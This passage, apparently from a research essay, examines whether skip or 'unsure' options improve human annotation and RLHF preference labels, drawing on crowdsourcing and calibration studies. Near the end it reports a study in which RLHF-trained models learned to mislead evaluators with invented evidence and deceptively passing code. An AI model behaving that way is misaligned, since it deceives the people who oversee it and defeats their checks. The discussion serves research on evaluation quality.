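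Skipping can do more than separate easy items from hard ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any of its wrong ones. If this ideal classifier is 60% accurate under forced choice, it makes no errors until coverage reaches 60%. At higher coverage $c$, its accuracy is $0.6/c$, which is 75% at 80% coverage.

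At 40% coverage, the annotator in the third row of the table is 32.5 points below this ideal. Rabanser and Papernot divide such gaps into several parts, including ranking error, which is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong items. Her ranking error is only 3.75 points, because she scores 67.5% and would score 71.25% if she kept all 200 easy pairs and 200 of the hard ones. The other 28.75 points come from not knowing which of her answers within each group are right. Practice at spotting hard pairs would therefore improve her accuracy little at this coverage. Learning to solve the hard problems would help more, if they can be solved from what she is shown.

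Correcting overconfidence doesn't necessarily help either. If the correction keeps a classifier's scores in the same order, the classifier accepts the same items at any coverage, so the accuracy-coverage curve stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, a common correction that can change the order slightly, made the confidence scores much more accurate but left the gap to the ideal curve largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed which items ranked highest.

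Telling an annotator that she is overconfident could have a similarly limited effect. She might skip more often, which moves her along the curve, but she would need new information, such as a second opinion, to improve the curve.

### What carries over to people

Koriat and Goldsmith's model of human answering resembles Chow's rule. A person thinks of a best answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it if that probability passes a threshold. In simulations where half of the person's answers were correct but confidence had no relation to correctness, raising the threshold left accuracy at 50% and only reduced the number of correct answers. When confidence separated right from wrong perfectly, accuracy reached 100% and no correct answers were lost. As with classifiers, skipping raises accuracy only if confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. How well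 real annotators' confidence separates the two is an empirical question.

A curve measured on one batch of data may also not hold for the next, whether people or machines do the labeling. Rabanser and Papernot found that classifiers fell further below the ideal as the test images differed more from the training images, for example when they added stronger corruption to photographs. Similarly, an annotator who knows which algebra problems to skip may not know which statistics problems to skip.

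Some of the theory relies on assumptions that are hard to meet with human annotators. El-Yaniv and Wiener study noise-free problems in which the classifier's candidate rules are known to include one that is always correct. If the classifier answers only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree, it never makes an error. Unanimous annotators can still be wrong, because they might all accept the same polished but incorrect solution.

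The most important practical difference between a classifier that abstains and an annotator who skips is that the classifier normally produces an answer and a score for every item, including those it declines. An engineer can raise the threshold to reduce errors, or lower it to keep more labels, without running the classifier again. An annotator with a skip button applies her own threshold before the project receives anything, so the project can measure her accuracy only at that threshold. If she was too cautious, the project can't recover the missing labels by changing a setting.

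A project may not know the confidence level below which an annotator skips. It can set a threshold to suit its budget and the quality it needs, as Shah and Zhou suggest, but two annotators following the same instructions can still apply different ones. If one skips below 90% confidence and the other below 55%, the first leaves out some answers that are much more reliable than some the second provides.

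The confidence people need before they answer also depends on incentives. When the fine for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, answering has a positive expected payoff above 50% confidence. When the fine is ten times the reward, confidence must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. Students in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment gave 26.9 answers on average under the large fine and 30.9 under the small one. The larger fine raised accuracy from 76.4% to 88.1% for written answers and from 84.4% to 91.1% for multiple choice. *No Special K!* (2007) also used different penalties to change how willing people were to answer questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. A project that changes its pay partway through may therefore change which items get labeled, even if the annotators and instructions stay the same.

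A project can keep more control by asking for an answer and a confidence rating on every item, as in the first round of the students' test. It can set the threshold afterwards and draw the whole curve, if it has correct answers for enough of the items. However, annotators spend time on items whose labels the project may discard. Shah and Zhou's interface with several confidence levels is a compromise. The project can later discard the "moderately sure" answers as well, but it still has no answers for skipped items.

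## What happened when experiments added a skip option?

The main evidence from paid annotators comes from experiments that Shah and Zhou ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk between June and October 2013. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, and majority votes over their answers were usually more accurate. But those workers also earned their bonuses under a stricter rule, so the skip option may explain only part of the improvement.

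### Nine tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou set nine tasks. Five were multiple choice, and in the other four workers typed out what they saw or heard. Each task came in three versions:

- The conventional version offered no way to skip and paid a bonus for each correct answer to a gold question.
- The skip version added "I'm not sure", along with a bonus that grew with each correct gold answer and fell to zero after a single wrong one.
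- The graded version also asked workers whether they were "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure" of each answer.

Each version of each task had 35 workers, for a total of 945 worker-tasks. Workers could take part only if they had completed at least 100 earlier tasks and had at least 95% of their past work approved.

The table compares the conventional and skip versions. "Break-even confidence" is the confidence above which answering earned a worker more, on average, than skipping. The highest bonuses follow from the paper's payment rules.

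| Task | Questions | Possible answers | Break-even confidence | Highest bonus, conventional | Highest bonus, skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot the Golden Gate Bridge | 21 | 2 | 67% | 15 cents | 20 cents |
| Name the breed of a dog | 85 | 10 | 50% | 56 cents | 100 cents |
| Match leaders to countries | 20 | 4 | 33% | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| Match flags to continents | 126 | 4 | 50% | 32 cents | 51 cents |
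| Identify textures | 24 | 8 | 50% | 40 cents | 50 cents |
| Type licence plates | 18 | Free text | 33% | 40 cents | 50 cents |
| Type a blurry film certificate | 11 | Free text | 33% | 40 cents | 50 cents |
| Type a blurry play script | 12 | Free text | 33% | 40 cents | 50 cents |
| Type out audio clips | 10 | Free text | 33% | 40 cents | 50 cents |

The break-even confidence was often low, and in those tasks the bonus discouraged only the weakest guesses. For example, a worker who was 40% sure of a licence plate would earn more on average by typing it than by skipping, even though she would probably be wrong.

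Workers got a much smaller share of the questions they attempted wrong in the skip and graded versions than in the conventional one. In the graded version, their more confident answers were more often right. Shah and Zhou show the error rates for each task in bar charts but don't state them in the text.

Error among attempted questions should fall if workers skip their worst guesses. The accuracy of the final labels matters more to a project, though, and skipping leaves fewer answers to combine. To test the effect on final labels, Shah and Zhou took the five multiple-choice tasks, drew 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 of the 35 workers at random, and used the majority answer to each question. They repeated each draw 1,000 times. When options tied, they gave partial credit, so a correct answer that tied with one wrong answer counted as half right. The skip version had lower error in most cases, and in many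 of them its error was at most half that of the version without skipping.

This comparison holds the number of workers fixed, so the skip option leaves fewer labels, which makes the result more impressive. Suppose five workers see a photograph of a Pekinese. Two recognise the breed, and the other three guess Shih-Tzu because the two breeds look alike. The wrong answer wins three to two. If those three skip, the photograph gets the correct label from two votes instead of the wrong one from five.

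"Most cases" also means that skipping did not always help. The paper's introduction is more positive than its results section and describes data quality as having "consistently improved".

Repeating the draw 1,000 times averages out the luck of which workers end up in a given group of five, but each version still had only 35 workers, so the results depend partly on who those people were. Shah and Zhou also don't describe assigning workers to versions at random. Mechanical Turk workers choose their own tasks, so a bonus that a single mistake could wipe out may have discouraged careless workers from taking the task.

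### Was it the option or the bonus?

Workers with the skip version had three reasons to make fewer errors. They could skip, the instructions told them to skip when they were unsure, and a wrong answer to a gold question cost them the whole bonus. The risk of losing the bonus could raise accuracy even without a skip button, because it gives workers a reason to look longer at a blurry licence plate.

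A worker who made no mistakes could also earn more in the skip version of every task. The highest possible bonus was about a quarter larger in the typing tasks and twice as large in the task of matching leaders to countries. Total spending was similar, and in most cases lower, presumably because many workers made an error and lost their bonus.

A larger penalty can by itself raise accuracy substantially. In Koriat and Goldsmith's general-knowledge test, two groups could leave answers blank, and the group that faced the larger fine was almost 12 points more accurate on the answers it wrote.

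The exact payment rule may have mattered little on Mechanical Turk. Shah and Zhou doubt that workers can fully understand such a rule after a handful of tasks worth at most a few dollars, and they would not expect moderately different amounts to have changed the results much. If they are right, few workers were comparing their confidence with a break-even point of 33% or 67%. Workers were probably reacting to the new button, the instruction to use it, and the general idea that mistakes would cost them money. It is still unclear how much of the effect came from the button and how much from the threat of losing money.

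Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They wanted to see whether the scheme could work in practice and whether workers would object to it, and they received no negative comments. The combined effect of the button and the bonus is what matters to a project that plans to adopt both, but a project that pays a flat rate and only adds a button can't count on the same gain.

### Free and forced answers from the same people

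Memory researchers have long worried about comparisons that change two things at once. Koriat and Goldsmith (1994) proposed classifying memory tests by whether people produce an answer or select one, whether they may withhold answers, and whether the score measures quantity or accuracy. A written test that allows blanks differs from a multiple-choice test that doesn't in two of these ways, so if people are more accurate on the written test, the reason could be the format or the freedom to leave blanks.

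The distinction between quantity and accuracy matters just as much for annotation. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) define accuracy as the share of answered items that a person gets right, and quantity as the share of all items presented that the person gets right. Accuracy is the same as retained accuracy, and quantity is coverage multiplied by retained accuracy. Under forced choice, quantity and accuracy are equal because every item has an answer.

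When the students could leave blanks in the second round of the general-knowledge test, a larger share of the answers they gave was correct, but they gave fewer correct answers in total. Those who faced the smaller fine gave about six fewer out of 60. Koriat and Goldsmith describe this trade-off as the usual result.

This experiment also introduced two changes at once, fines and the option to leave answers blank. Unlike in the Mechanical Turk experiments, the same students answered the same questions under both conditions. They changed only about one answer in a hundred, so the money can't have improved the answers themselves by much. Any larger effect could only have been on which answers they left out.

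The same feature makes the experiment a poor guide to how a skip option affects effort. By the second round, the students had already thought about every question and settled on an answer, so they had little opportunity to cut their effort short by skipping. An annotator can usually skip an item when she first sees it. She might give up on a difficult item after five seconds and use the time elsewhere, or skip one that she would have solved with another minute's work.

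### Five annotators and a simulated crowd

Zhong, Tang and Zhou (2015), in *Active Learning from Crowds with Unsure Option*, studied the option in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which items to have labelled, usually those whose labels are likely to improve the model most. With several annotators, it must also choose whom to ask. The researchers wanted to know whether an "unsure" reply could help with both choices.

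Zhong and colleagues asked five people from their university to sort 1,000 tweets into four topics: jobs, music, the wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton, and the killing of Osama bin Laden. The annotators could also answer "I'm unsure". The tweets' hashtags served as the correct answers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the counts in their paper.

| Annotator | Correct | Wrong | Unsure | Coverage | Retained accuracy |
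|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 580 | 22 | 398 | 60.2% | 96.3% |
| A2 | 732 | 33 | 235 | 76.5% | 95.7% |
| A3 | 660 | 73 | 267 | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| A4 | 425 | 89 | 486 | 51.4% | 82.7% |
| A5 | 741 | 47 | 212 | 78.8% | 94.0% |

All five annotators used the skip option heavily. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that forcing a choice could have introduced many poor labels. They may be right, but the annotators never labeled the tweets they were unsure about, so it is unknown how much the option improved the labels.

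The counts in the table are consistent with a wide range of gains from the option, as annotator A1's case shows. If she had guessed at random among the four topics on her 398 unsure tweets, she would have labeled about 100 of them correctly. Her accuracy under forced choice would then have been 68%, and the option would have raised it by 28 points. If she was cautious and would have labeled 90% of them correctly, her forced-choice accuracy would have been about 94%. The option would then have raised it by only 2.5 points, and the project would have lost 358 correct labels.

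Annotators who skipped more were not reliably more accurate. A4 was unsure about almost half the tweets and still had the lowest accuracy on the tweets they answered, while A2 and A5 skipped the least and got at least 94% of their answers right. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but a high skip rate isn't necessarily a sign of care. It can also mean that the annotator finds the whole task difficult, including the items they answer.

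Some of the 264 answers that count as wrong based on the hashtags may be defensible, since a tweet about the music at the royal wedding could reasonably go under either topic.

Zhong and colleagues compared the "unsure" option with forced choice, but only in a simulation. They divided each of three standard datasets, including one on diabetes, into clusters of similar cases and created ten artificial annotators, each expert in one cluster. The annotators were right 90% to 100% of the time inside their own cluster. Outside it, they were right 50% to 60% of the time if they had to answer, and they always replied "unsure" if they had that option.

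Three existing algorithms received far fewer wrong labels when the artificial annotators could say "unsure", but these settings almost guarantee that result. If an artificial annotator receives 100 cases, 20 of them from its own cluster, it gives about 63 correct labels and 37 wrong ones when forced to choose. With the "unsure" option, it gives about 19 correct labels, 1 wrong one and 80 "unsure" replies. The artificial annotators are set up to always recognize cases outside their expertise, and a real experiment would mainly have to find out whether people can do the same.

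The real annotators were unsure about 32% of tweets on average, compared with about four-fifths of replies in the simulation. About 8% of the labels they gave were wrong.

More usefully, an algorithm can learn from "unsure" answers which items each annotator is able to judge. Zhong and colleagues' ALCU-SVM trains a separate model of each annotator, using the items she labelled as positive examples and those she marked "unsure" as negative ones. The algorithm looks for items near the boundary between two classes, where a label would be most informative, and gives priority to those that at least one annotator seems able to judge. It then sends the chosen item to the annotator whose model gives the highest score. If the most informative item seems too hard for everyone, the algorithm still sends it to the best available annotator, since the models may be wrong early on.

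On the tweets, ALCU-SVM produced a more accurate classifier than the three existing algorithms, which discarded the "unsure" replies. This is good evidence that a project should record annotators' doubt, but it doesn't show that annotators should have the option to reply "unsure", because they had it under all four algorithms. Zhong and colleagues also point out that their approach could work less well when annotators are falsely confident, because it relies on an annotator's labels for the kinds of items she tends to answer.

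*DualLabel* (Chang, He and colleagues, 2022) cites the study for more than it can support. It lists the study among those showing the value of uncertain data and repeats the claim that an "unsure" option would significantly benefit active learning, but doesn't mention that the comparison with forced choice used artificial annotators.

### A second guess instead of a skip

Chang and colleagues tested a different way to express doubt. They had 24 Mechanical Turk workers label photographs of dogs by choosing from 12 breeds. Workers picked one breed per photograph in the ordinary interface and could add a less confident second choice in the new one. Every worker labelled 60 photographs with each interface, and the researchers varied the order of the interfaces and which photographs appeared in each.

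Workers still had to give a first choice before adding a second, so they could not abstain. But the study is a rare case in which real annotators worked both with and without a way to express doubt, and having one did not make their first choices more accurate. Workers got 75% right with the ordinary interface and 71.1% with the new one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was wider on the easier photographs, at 78.4% against 70.5%, but also not significant. Only 12% of the second choices were right.

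The new interface saved time on the harder photographs, where workers took an average of 9 minutes 36 seconds for 60 images instead of 12 minutes 25 seconds. They were no more accurate on the easier photographs, so they apparently didn't use the saved time to make better first choices there.

Workers' comments suggest that giving annotators a way to express doubt can either reassure them or make them less sure. One worker felt less anxious with two choices, calling the second "insurance against being wrong", while another thought that having two options encouraged second-guessing. A skip button might likewise relieve an annotator of decisions she can't make, or make her doubt answers she would otherwise have given correctly.

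Workers used the second choice about as often on easy photographs (476 of 720) as on hard ones (481 of 720). They may have judged difficulty poorly, but the two sets were also more alike for people than the labels "easy" and "hard" suggest. Chang and colleagues had sorted the breeds by how well a classifier recognised them, and people using the ordinary interface got 78.4% of the easy photographs and 71.6% of the hard ones right. An experiment on skipping should therefore measure difficulty by people's performance rather than a classifier's.

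### The missing experiment on preference labels

All of these studies used questions with a correct answer. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment on preference labels that randomly gives only some annotators a skip option, though a small or recent one would be easy to miss. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that technical reports often give only partial reasons for their annotation choices, or none. Designers have little direct evidence to justify either forced choice or a skip button.

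A good experiment would give two randomly assigned groups the same pairs of responses, the same instructions and the same flat payment for every pair they see. One group would also get a "can't tell" button and a sentence explaining it. Some pairs should have a checkable answer, such as two programs, only one of which passes a set of hidden tests. Others should be ordinary preference pairs, such as two drafts of an apology.

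After the last pair, the researchers would show each annotator the pairs she had skipped and ask her to choose anyway. They shouldn't tell annotators this in advance, because someone who knows that skipped pairs will come back has little reason to skip. The forced-choice group should also judge some pairs a second time. Otherwise only the skip group would see difficult pairs twice, and the second look might improve its late answers, or tiredness might make them worse.

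For the pairs with checkable answers, the researchers could then divide any improvement into two parts. Let $F$ be the accuracy of the forced-choice group. In the skip group, let $c$ be coverage, $A_k$ the accuracy of the labels given at first, $A_s$ the accuracy of the later answers to skipped pairs, and $A$ the accuracy of both together. Then

$$A_k - F = (1-c)(A_k - A_s) + (A - F)$$

The term $(1-c)(A_k - A_s)$ is the gain from leaving out weak answers, and $A - F$ is any change in answer quality. Suppose the forced-choice group gets 70% right. The skip group labels 80% of the pairs and gets 78% of those right. When it then has to choose on the skipped pairs, it gets 50% right, so its accuracy across all pairs is 72.4%. Of the 8-point improvement from 70% to 78%, 5.6 points come from leaving out weak answers and 2.4 from better answers. If annotators had become lazier or more doubtful,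 $A - F$ would be negative, but the accuracy of the kept labels alone would not show the decline.

Detecting an effect as small as 2.4 points would take a large study. Among Chang and colleagues' workers, accuracy with the ordinary interface had a standard deviation of 9.65 points. If preference annotators varied as much, a study with 35 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.5 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 2.4 points would require about 250 people per group. Fewer people would be needed if each annotator used both interfaces, as in Chang and colleagues' study, but someone who has just had a skip button may work differently once it disappears.

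The researchers could separate the effect of the skip button from that of pay by adding two more groups, one with the button and one without, who lose a bonus after a wrong answer to a gold question. Comparing the two groups without the button would show the effect of the threatened loss, and comparing the two groups on flat pay would show the effect of the button, which the Mechanical Turk experiments could not isolate.

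The apology drafts need a different test because neither choice is simply right. The researchers could require annotators to choose a draft from each skipped pair twice, some days apart, with the positions swapped the second time. An annotator who picks at random would choose the same draft both times in about half of the pairs. If annotators chose the same draft both times in 75% of the pairs, they probably had weak preferences that went unrecorded when they skipped. Swapping the positions would also identify annotators who always pick the draft on the left, because they would never choose the same draft twice.

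Researchers would also want to know whether the skip group's labels train a better model, but standard metrics may not show it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their preferences, and that the resulting instability carried into reward models without visibly changing standard evaluation metrics. A reward model trained on the skip group's data could therefore score no better even if the labels were more reliable. A more informative test would use each group's reward model to choose between new responses, then have new annotators judge the chosen responses without knowing which model chose them.

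The researchers should also check whether skipping changes which kinds of responses annotators appear to prefer. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent annotators, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Skipping could cause a similar shift if, for example, annotators who dislike long answers are quicker to press "can't tell" on pairs that contain one. The researchers could detect this by using the later forced choices to compare how often annotators favoured the longer response in pairs they had skipped and in pairs they hadn't.

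## Do annotators recognise the items they would get wrong?

Annotators recognise some of the items they would get wrong, but a large recent dataset suggests they can miss most of them. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), Totakura, Singh and colleagues paid freelancers on Upwork to sort texts into categories and told them to enter 0 if they were unsure. The freelancers gave far more wrong labels than zeros.

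### Many errors and few zeros

The researchers used three sets of 3,000 texts. Workers sorted news articles into world, sports, business, or science and technology. They sorted customers' complaints about financial products into six categories, such as "mortgage" and "debt collection", and film plots from Wikipedia into four genres. Ten workers labelled the news articles, ten the complaints and nine the film plots.

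| Texts | Average accuracy | Average share skipped | Wrong labels per 100 texts | Largest share of errors that skipping can have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 74.1% | 3.4% | 22–25 | 12–13% |
| Complaints | 78.6% | 7.9% | 13–20 | 29–37% |
| Film plots | 56.5% | 3.0% | 40–42 | 7% |

The last two columns are calculated from the averages. Most of their entries are ranges because Totakura and colleagues don't state whether the accuracy figure counts skipped texts as wrong or excludes them. The final column assumes that workers would have mislabelled every text they skipped. Even on that generous assumption, workers skipped only about one in eight of the news articles they would have got wrong.

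The 78.6% accuracy figure for the complaints is probably retained accuracy, which leaves out skipped texts. In a later experiment, the researchers drew complaints and workers at random, and about 72% of the draws produced a correct label. The expected rate is 92.1% of 78.6%, or about 72%, if the accuracy figure leaves out skipped texts, and 78.6% if it counts them as wrong. If the figure is retained accuracy, the complaints are at the worse end of both ranges. The results for news articles weakly support this reading, but those for films don't.

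People can do much better than this. The students who faced the smaller fine in Koriat and Goldsmith's general-knowledge test avoided roughly four-fifths of their errors when they could leave answers blank. But they stood to lose money, and they had already rated their confidence in every answer. The Upwork workers earned four cents per text whether they labelled or skipped it. The tasks also differ, since people often notice when they can't recall a fact, whereas a news article always seems to fit some category.

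Some of the Upwork errors were probably careless. The instructions for the complaints gave an estimate of 20 to 25 hours for the whole job, or 24 to 30 seconds per text, though some complaints run to several hundred words. One worker filed an article about an American football game under science and technology. A skip option won't filter out guesses from workers who barely read the text, because they haven't read enough to feel unsure.

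Carelessness can't explain why all ten workers mislabelled the same 89 news articles. If each worker had erred independently about a quarter of the time, the chance of all ten mislabelling a given article would have been about one in a million. One of the articles said that currency traders were pessimistic about the dollar. Its benchmark label is world news, but nine workers chose business and one chose sports.

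The nine annotators had a sensible reason for their answer and little cause to doubt it. Neither a skip option nor a majority vote can correct an error like this, although a written rule about financial news might. Totakura and colleagues suggest letting annotators add a second choice, but few of the second choices in Chang and colleagues' dog experiment were right.

The film results are the hardest to interpret, because genre is partly a matter of opinion. All nine workers agreed with the benchmark on only 19 of the 3,000 plots. In one plot, which the benchmark labels comedy, a possessed man murders people and a town turns into zombies. Three workers chose horror, three drama, two comedy and one action, and nobody entered 0. Someone who calls this a horror film may be right to feel sure, so the 56.5% figure overstates how often workers failed to notice a real mistake.

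### Skipping does follow difficulty

The workers didn't skip at random. One complaint, about a car lender that kept ringing the customer at work, could go under vehicle loans or debt collection. Of the ten workers, three chose vehicle loans, three chose debt collection, one chose student loans and three entered 0.

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, found the same tendency across the complaints. They sorted the complaints by a classifier's predictive entropy, which is low when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one category and high when it spreads the probability over several. Workers skipped 2.8% of the complaints in the lowest-entropy tenth and 17.3% in the highest-entropy tenth.

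So workers noticed difficulty, but they still labelled more than four-fifths of the least clear complaints. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan did not examine how many of those labels were wrong. They replaced every label a worker gave with the benchmark label, so that they could study abstention separately from error. Also, a complaint that confuses a classifier may be easy for a person.

Individual workers labelled between about 75% and 97% of the same complaints. The worker who skipped most did so about eight times as often as the worker who skipped least, although both had the same instructions and pay. The one who skipped most may have known less about financial products or wanted more certainty before answering.

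The rates vary just as much in a smaller test with photographs. In *Learning with Unsure Responses* (2020), Takeoka, Dong and Oyamada asked five annotators to decide whether each image showed a dog or a wolf, with "unsure" as a third answer. The annotators chose "unsure" in 223 of 1,425 responses (15.6%).

| Annotator | Responses | "Unsure" | Share "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 45 | 11% |
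| 2 | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| 3 | 400 | 123 | 31% |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 400 | 37 | 9% |

To see whether the "unsure" answers fell on difficult images, Takeoka and colleagues measured each image's distance from the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from "dog" to "wolf". The nearest 160 images, 40% of the set, received 114 of the 223 "unsure" answers, compared with about 89 if the answers had been spread evenly. If every image received the same number of responses, annotators were unsure about 20% of the time near the boundary and 13% of the time elsewhere. The difference is modest, although Takeoka and colleagues write in the abstract that the images annotators are unsure about "always appear close" to the boundary.

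These annotators seem to have recognised more of their errors than the Upwork workers did. Their average accuracy was 92%, or roughly 96 wrong labels. If they would have mislabelled half of the 223 "unsure" images, they flagged a little over half of all the images they would have mislabelled.

One annotator was apparently an exception. Takeoka and colleagues list individual accuracies of 98%, 96%, 88%, 86% and 60% without matching them to the annotators in the table. The 60% must belong to annotator 4, because the average over all responses was 92%, and a 60% score from anyone with more responses would have pulled it below 90%. Annotator 4 therefore labelled 15 of 25 photographs correctly, little better than chance, and never answered "unsure". In Zhong and colleagues' tweet test, by contrast, the least accurate annotator skipped the most, so a project can't identify its weakest annotators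 from their skip rates.

### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

Psychologists have found that people are more overconfident on hard sets of questions than on easy ones, and often underconfident on very easy sets. This hard-easy effect may explain why annotators skip too little on difficult material.

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed much of the early evidence. In a typical test, a person decides whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, then gives the probability, from 50% to 100%, that her answer is right. Across 16 such experiments and parts of experiments, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were strongly correlated (0.91), so people noticed when a test was harder but didn't lower their confidence enough.

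A project that sets one confidence threshold for all its items will therefore get different results from different batches. If it tells annotators to skip whenever they are less than 70% sure, an annotator might label items in a hard batch where she feels 72% sure but is right only 55% of the time, and skip items in an easy batch where she feels 68% sure but would be right 80% of the time.

Raising the threshold helps less than one might expect because people tend to be overconfident. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) give typical results in which answers that people rated 70% likely to be right were right about 60% of the time, and answers rated 90% were right about 75% of the time. They also cite research in which people were wrong on about 20% of the answers they called completely certain, and were willing to bet money on those answers. On similar questions, annotators who skipped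 everything they weren't certain of would still get about one label in five wrong.

Certainty can be much more reliable when people have studied the material. In one experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, students took a multiple-choice exam for a college class and assigned probabilities to all four options. In 77% of their responses they gave one option a probability of 100%, and 98.7% of those choices were right. An annotator who says she is sure may be much more reliable on a subject she has just learned than on trivia.

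Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether experts are better at knowing the limits of their knowledge by giving psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on each set, and their confidence was no better calibrated on psychology. Expertise normally improves calibration on difficult questions because experts get more of them right, but this experiment showed no further benefit from having thought more about the subject.

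Averages can also hide the effect. In another experiment from the review, listeners identified words played over noise. After they practised on 12 tests of 75 items, scoring themselves after each one, their confidence matched their accuracy on average, but they were still overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about clearer ones. A project that compares an annotator's confidence with her accuracy across all its gold questions could miss the same problem, so it should check the hard questions separately.

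Researchers disagree about what causes the hard-easy effect. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, lists explanations including the way people think, experimenter bias, random error and statistical artefact. He derives the mathematical conditions for the effect and concludes that all types of judges show it in almost all cases. Part of the reason is that the more items people get right, the less room they have to overestimate their accuracy.

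Researchers can also create an artefact by how they choose "hard" questions, for instance by choosing the ones that the same people happened to get wrong. To guard against a related problem, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff took questions from an earlier test and gave a hard set to 48 new people and an easy set to 45 others. They found the same pattern. A project that uses a fixed threshold has to allow for this pattern, whatever its cause.

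Resolution can also be worse on difficult items. In perception experiments, people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well as the comparisons became harder. Feedback after each answer improved resolution on difficult tasks but didn't make people better calibrated.

### When annotators are close to guessing

An annotator who gets 50 of 100 two-option questions right may be guessing on all of them, in which case no skipping strategy will help. Or she may be right 90% of the time on 20 of the questions and 40% of the time on the other 80. Skipping those 80 could then raise her accuracy from 50% to 90%, but only if she can tell which ones they are.

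Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people two tasks that the researchers expected to be extremely difficult. In one, people decided whether a European or an Asian child had drawn each sketch. In the other, they used stock market charts to predict whether each share would be higher or lower three weeks later. People got 53% of the sketches and 47% of the shares right, and their accuracy didn't rise with their confidence. Keeping only the most confident answers would have left fewer labels of about the same quality.

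In another study from the same review, people assigned probabilities to five ranges for the future movement of share prices. They seemed to know that this was hard, because they put all the probability on one range in only 40 of 7,896 forecasts. But only 12 of those 40 forecasts were right.

A little training can improve both accuracy and calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave two groups ten samples of handwriting to study, then asked whether a European or an American had written each of ten new ones. Only one group was told the origins of the writers in the practice samples. That group got 71% right, compared with 51% for the other, and was much better calibrated. All the samples had been difficult to judge in advance, so the improvement didn't come from easy cases. If a project's annotators are close to guessing, showing them ten labelled examples may help more than adding an "unsure"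 button.

This kind of knowledge helps when an item is hard because of its subject. It may help less when the item contains a persuasive argument for the wrong answer, as some language model outputs do.

### Answers that win approval without being right

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human preferences. If annotators approve some wrong answers, the model can learn to produce more like them.

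Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own inputs.

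The researchers compared evaluators' judgements of models before and after RLHF. They trained the reading model with two reward models, one built from human judgements of similar arguments and one from Chatbot Arena preferences. For programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after RLHF |
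|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers with wrong answers. Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after RLHF across the three cases, although the models had barely become more accurate.

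In the reading task, the evaluators were not much better than chance even before RLHF. After RLHF with the reward model built from similar arguments, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The evaluators' feedback suggests why they didn't notice. The reading model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments, some with subtle errors about cause and effect. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, had fewer of the common mistakes people look for, and often passed every test the evaluators tried. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

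These signs, such as a failed test or an argument that contradicts itself, would normally lead an annotator to doubt the output and skip. When training removes the signs but not the error, she has less reason to press "unsure", though her judgement is no more accurate.

Wen and colleagues asked evaluators to give their confidence as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and found that they approved wrong outputs more confidently after RLHF. The researchers warn against taking the numbers at face value, because they had set the pay to discourage the 50% answer. In the programming task, an evaluator with an even chance of being right would earn an average of $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for answering 50%. The researchers also counted a 50% answer as a rejection of the output. The experiment shows that RLHF can make evaluators worse, but these rules mean it can't be used to estimate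 how many errors a genuine skip option would have caught.

The models were also small by today's standards, with about seven billion parameters each, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. It is uncertain whether the strongest current models mislead people as often, because few published studies seem to have measured how accurate and confident people are when judging those models' answers.

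*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) offers related evidence about the wording of answers. In a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, 15.2% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39.2% and 49.0% for two Llama models. The Llama models were about equally accurate whether their wording was firm or hesitant. An annotator who stops doubting an answer because it is firmly worded will therefore skip fewer of the Llama models' answers without judging them any better. All three models are now old, so these error rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

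### Honest ignorance and persuasive error

An annotator who knows she can't follow a proof can use a skip option to report that. But she feels sure that polished wrong solutions, like those in the earlier set of 1,000 comparisons, are correct, so she answers incorrectly instead of skipping.

In a hypothetical case, an annotator checks 100 answers from an early version of a model and 100 from a later version whose errors are more persuasive. She correctly judges 95% of the answers she is able to judge and 10% of the persuasive errors, and she skips every answer she knows she can't judge.

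| | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
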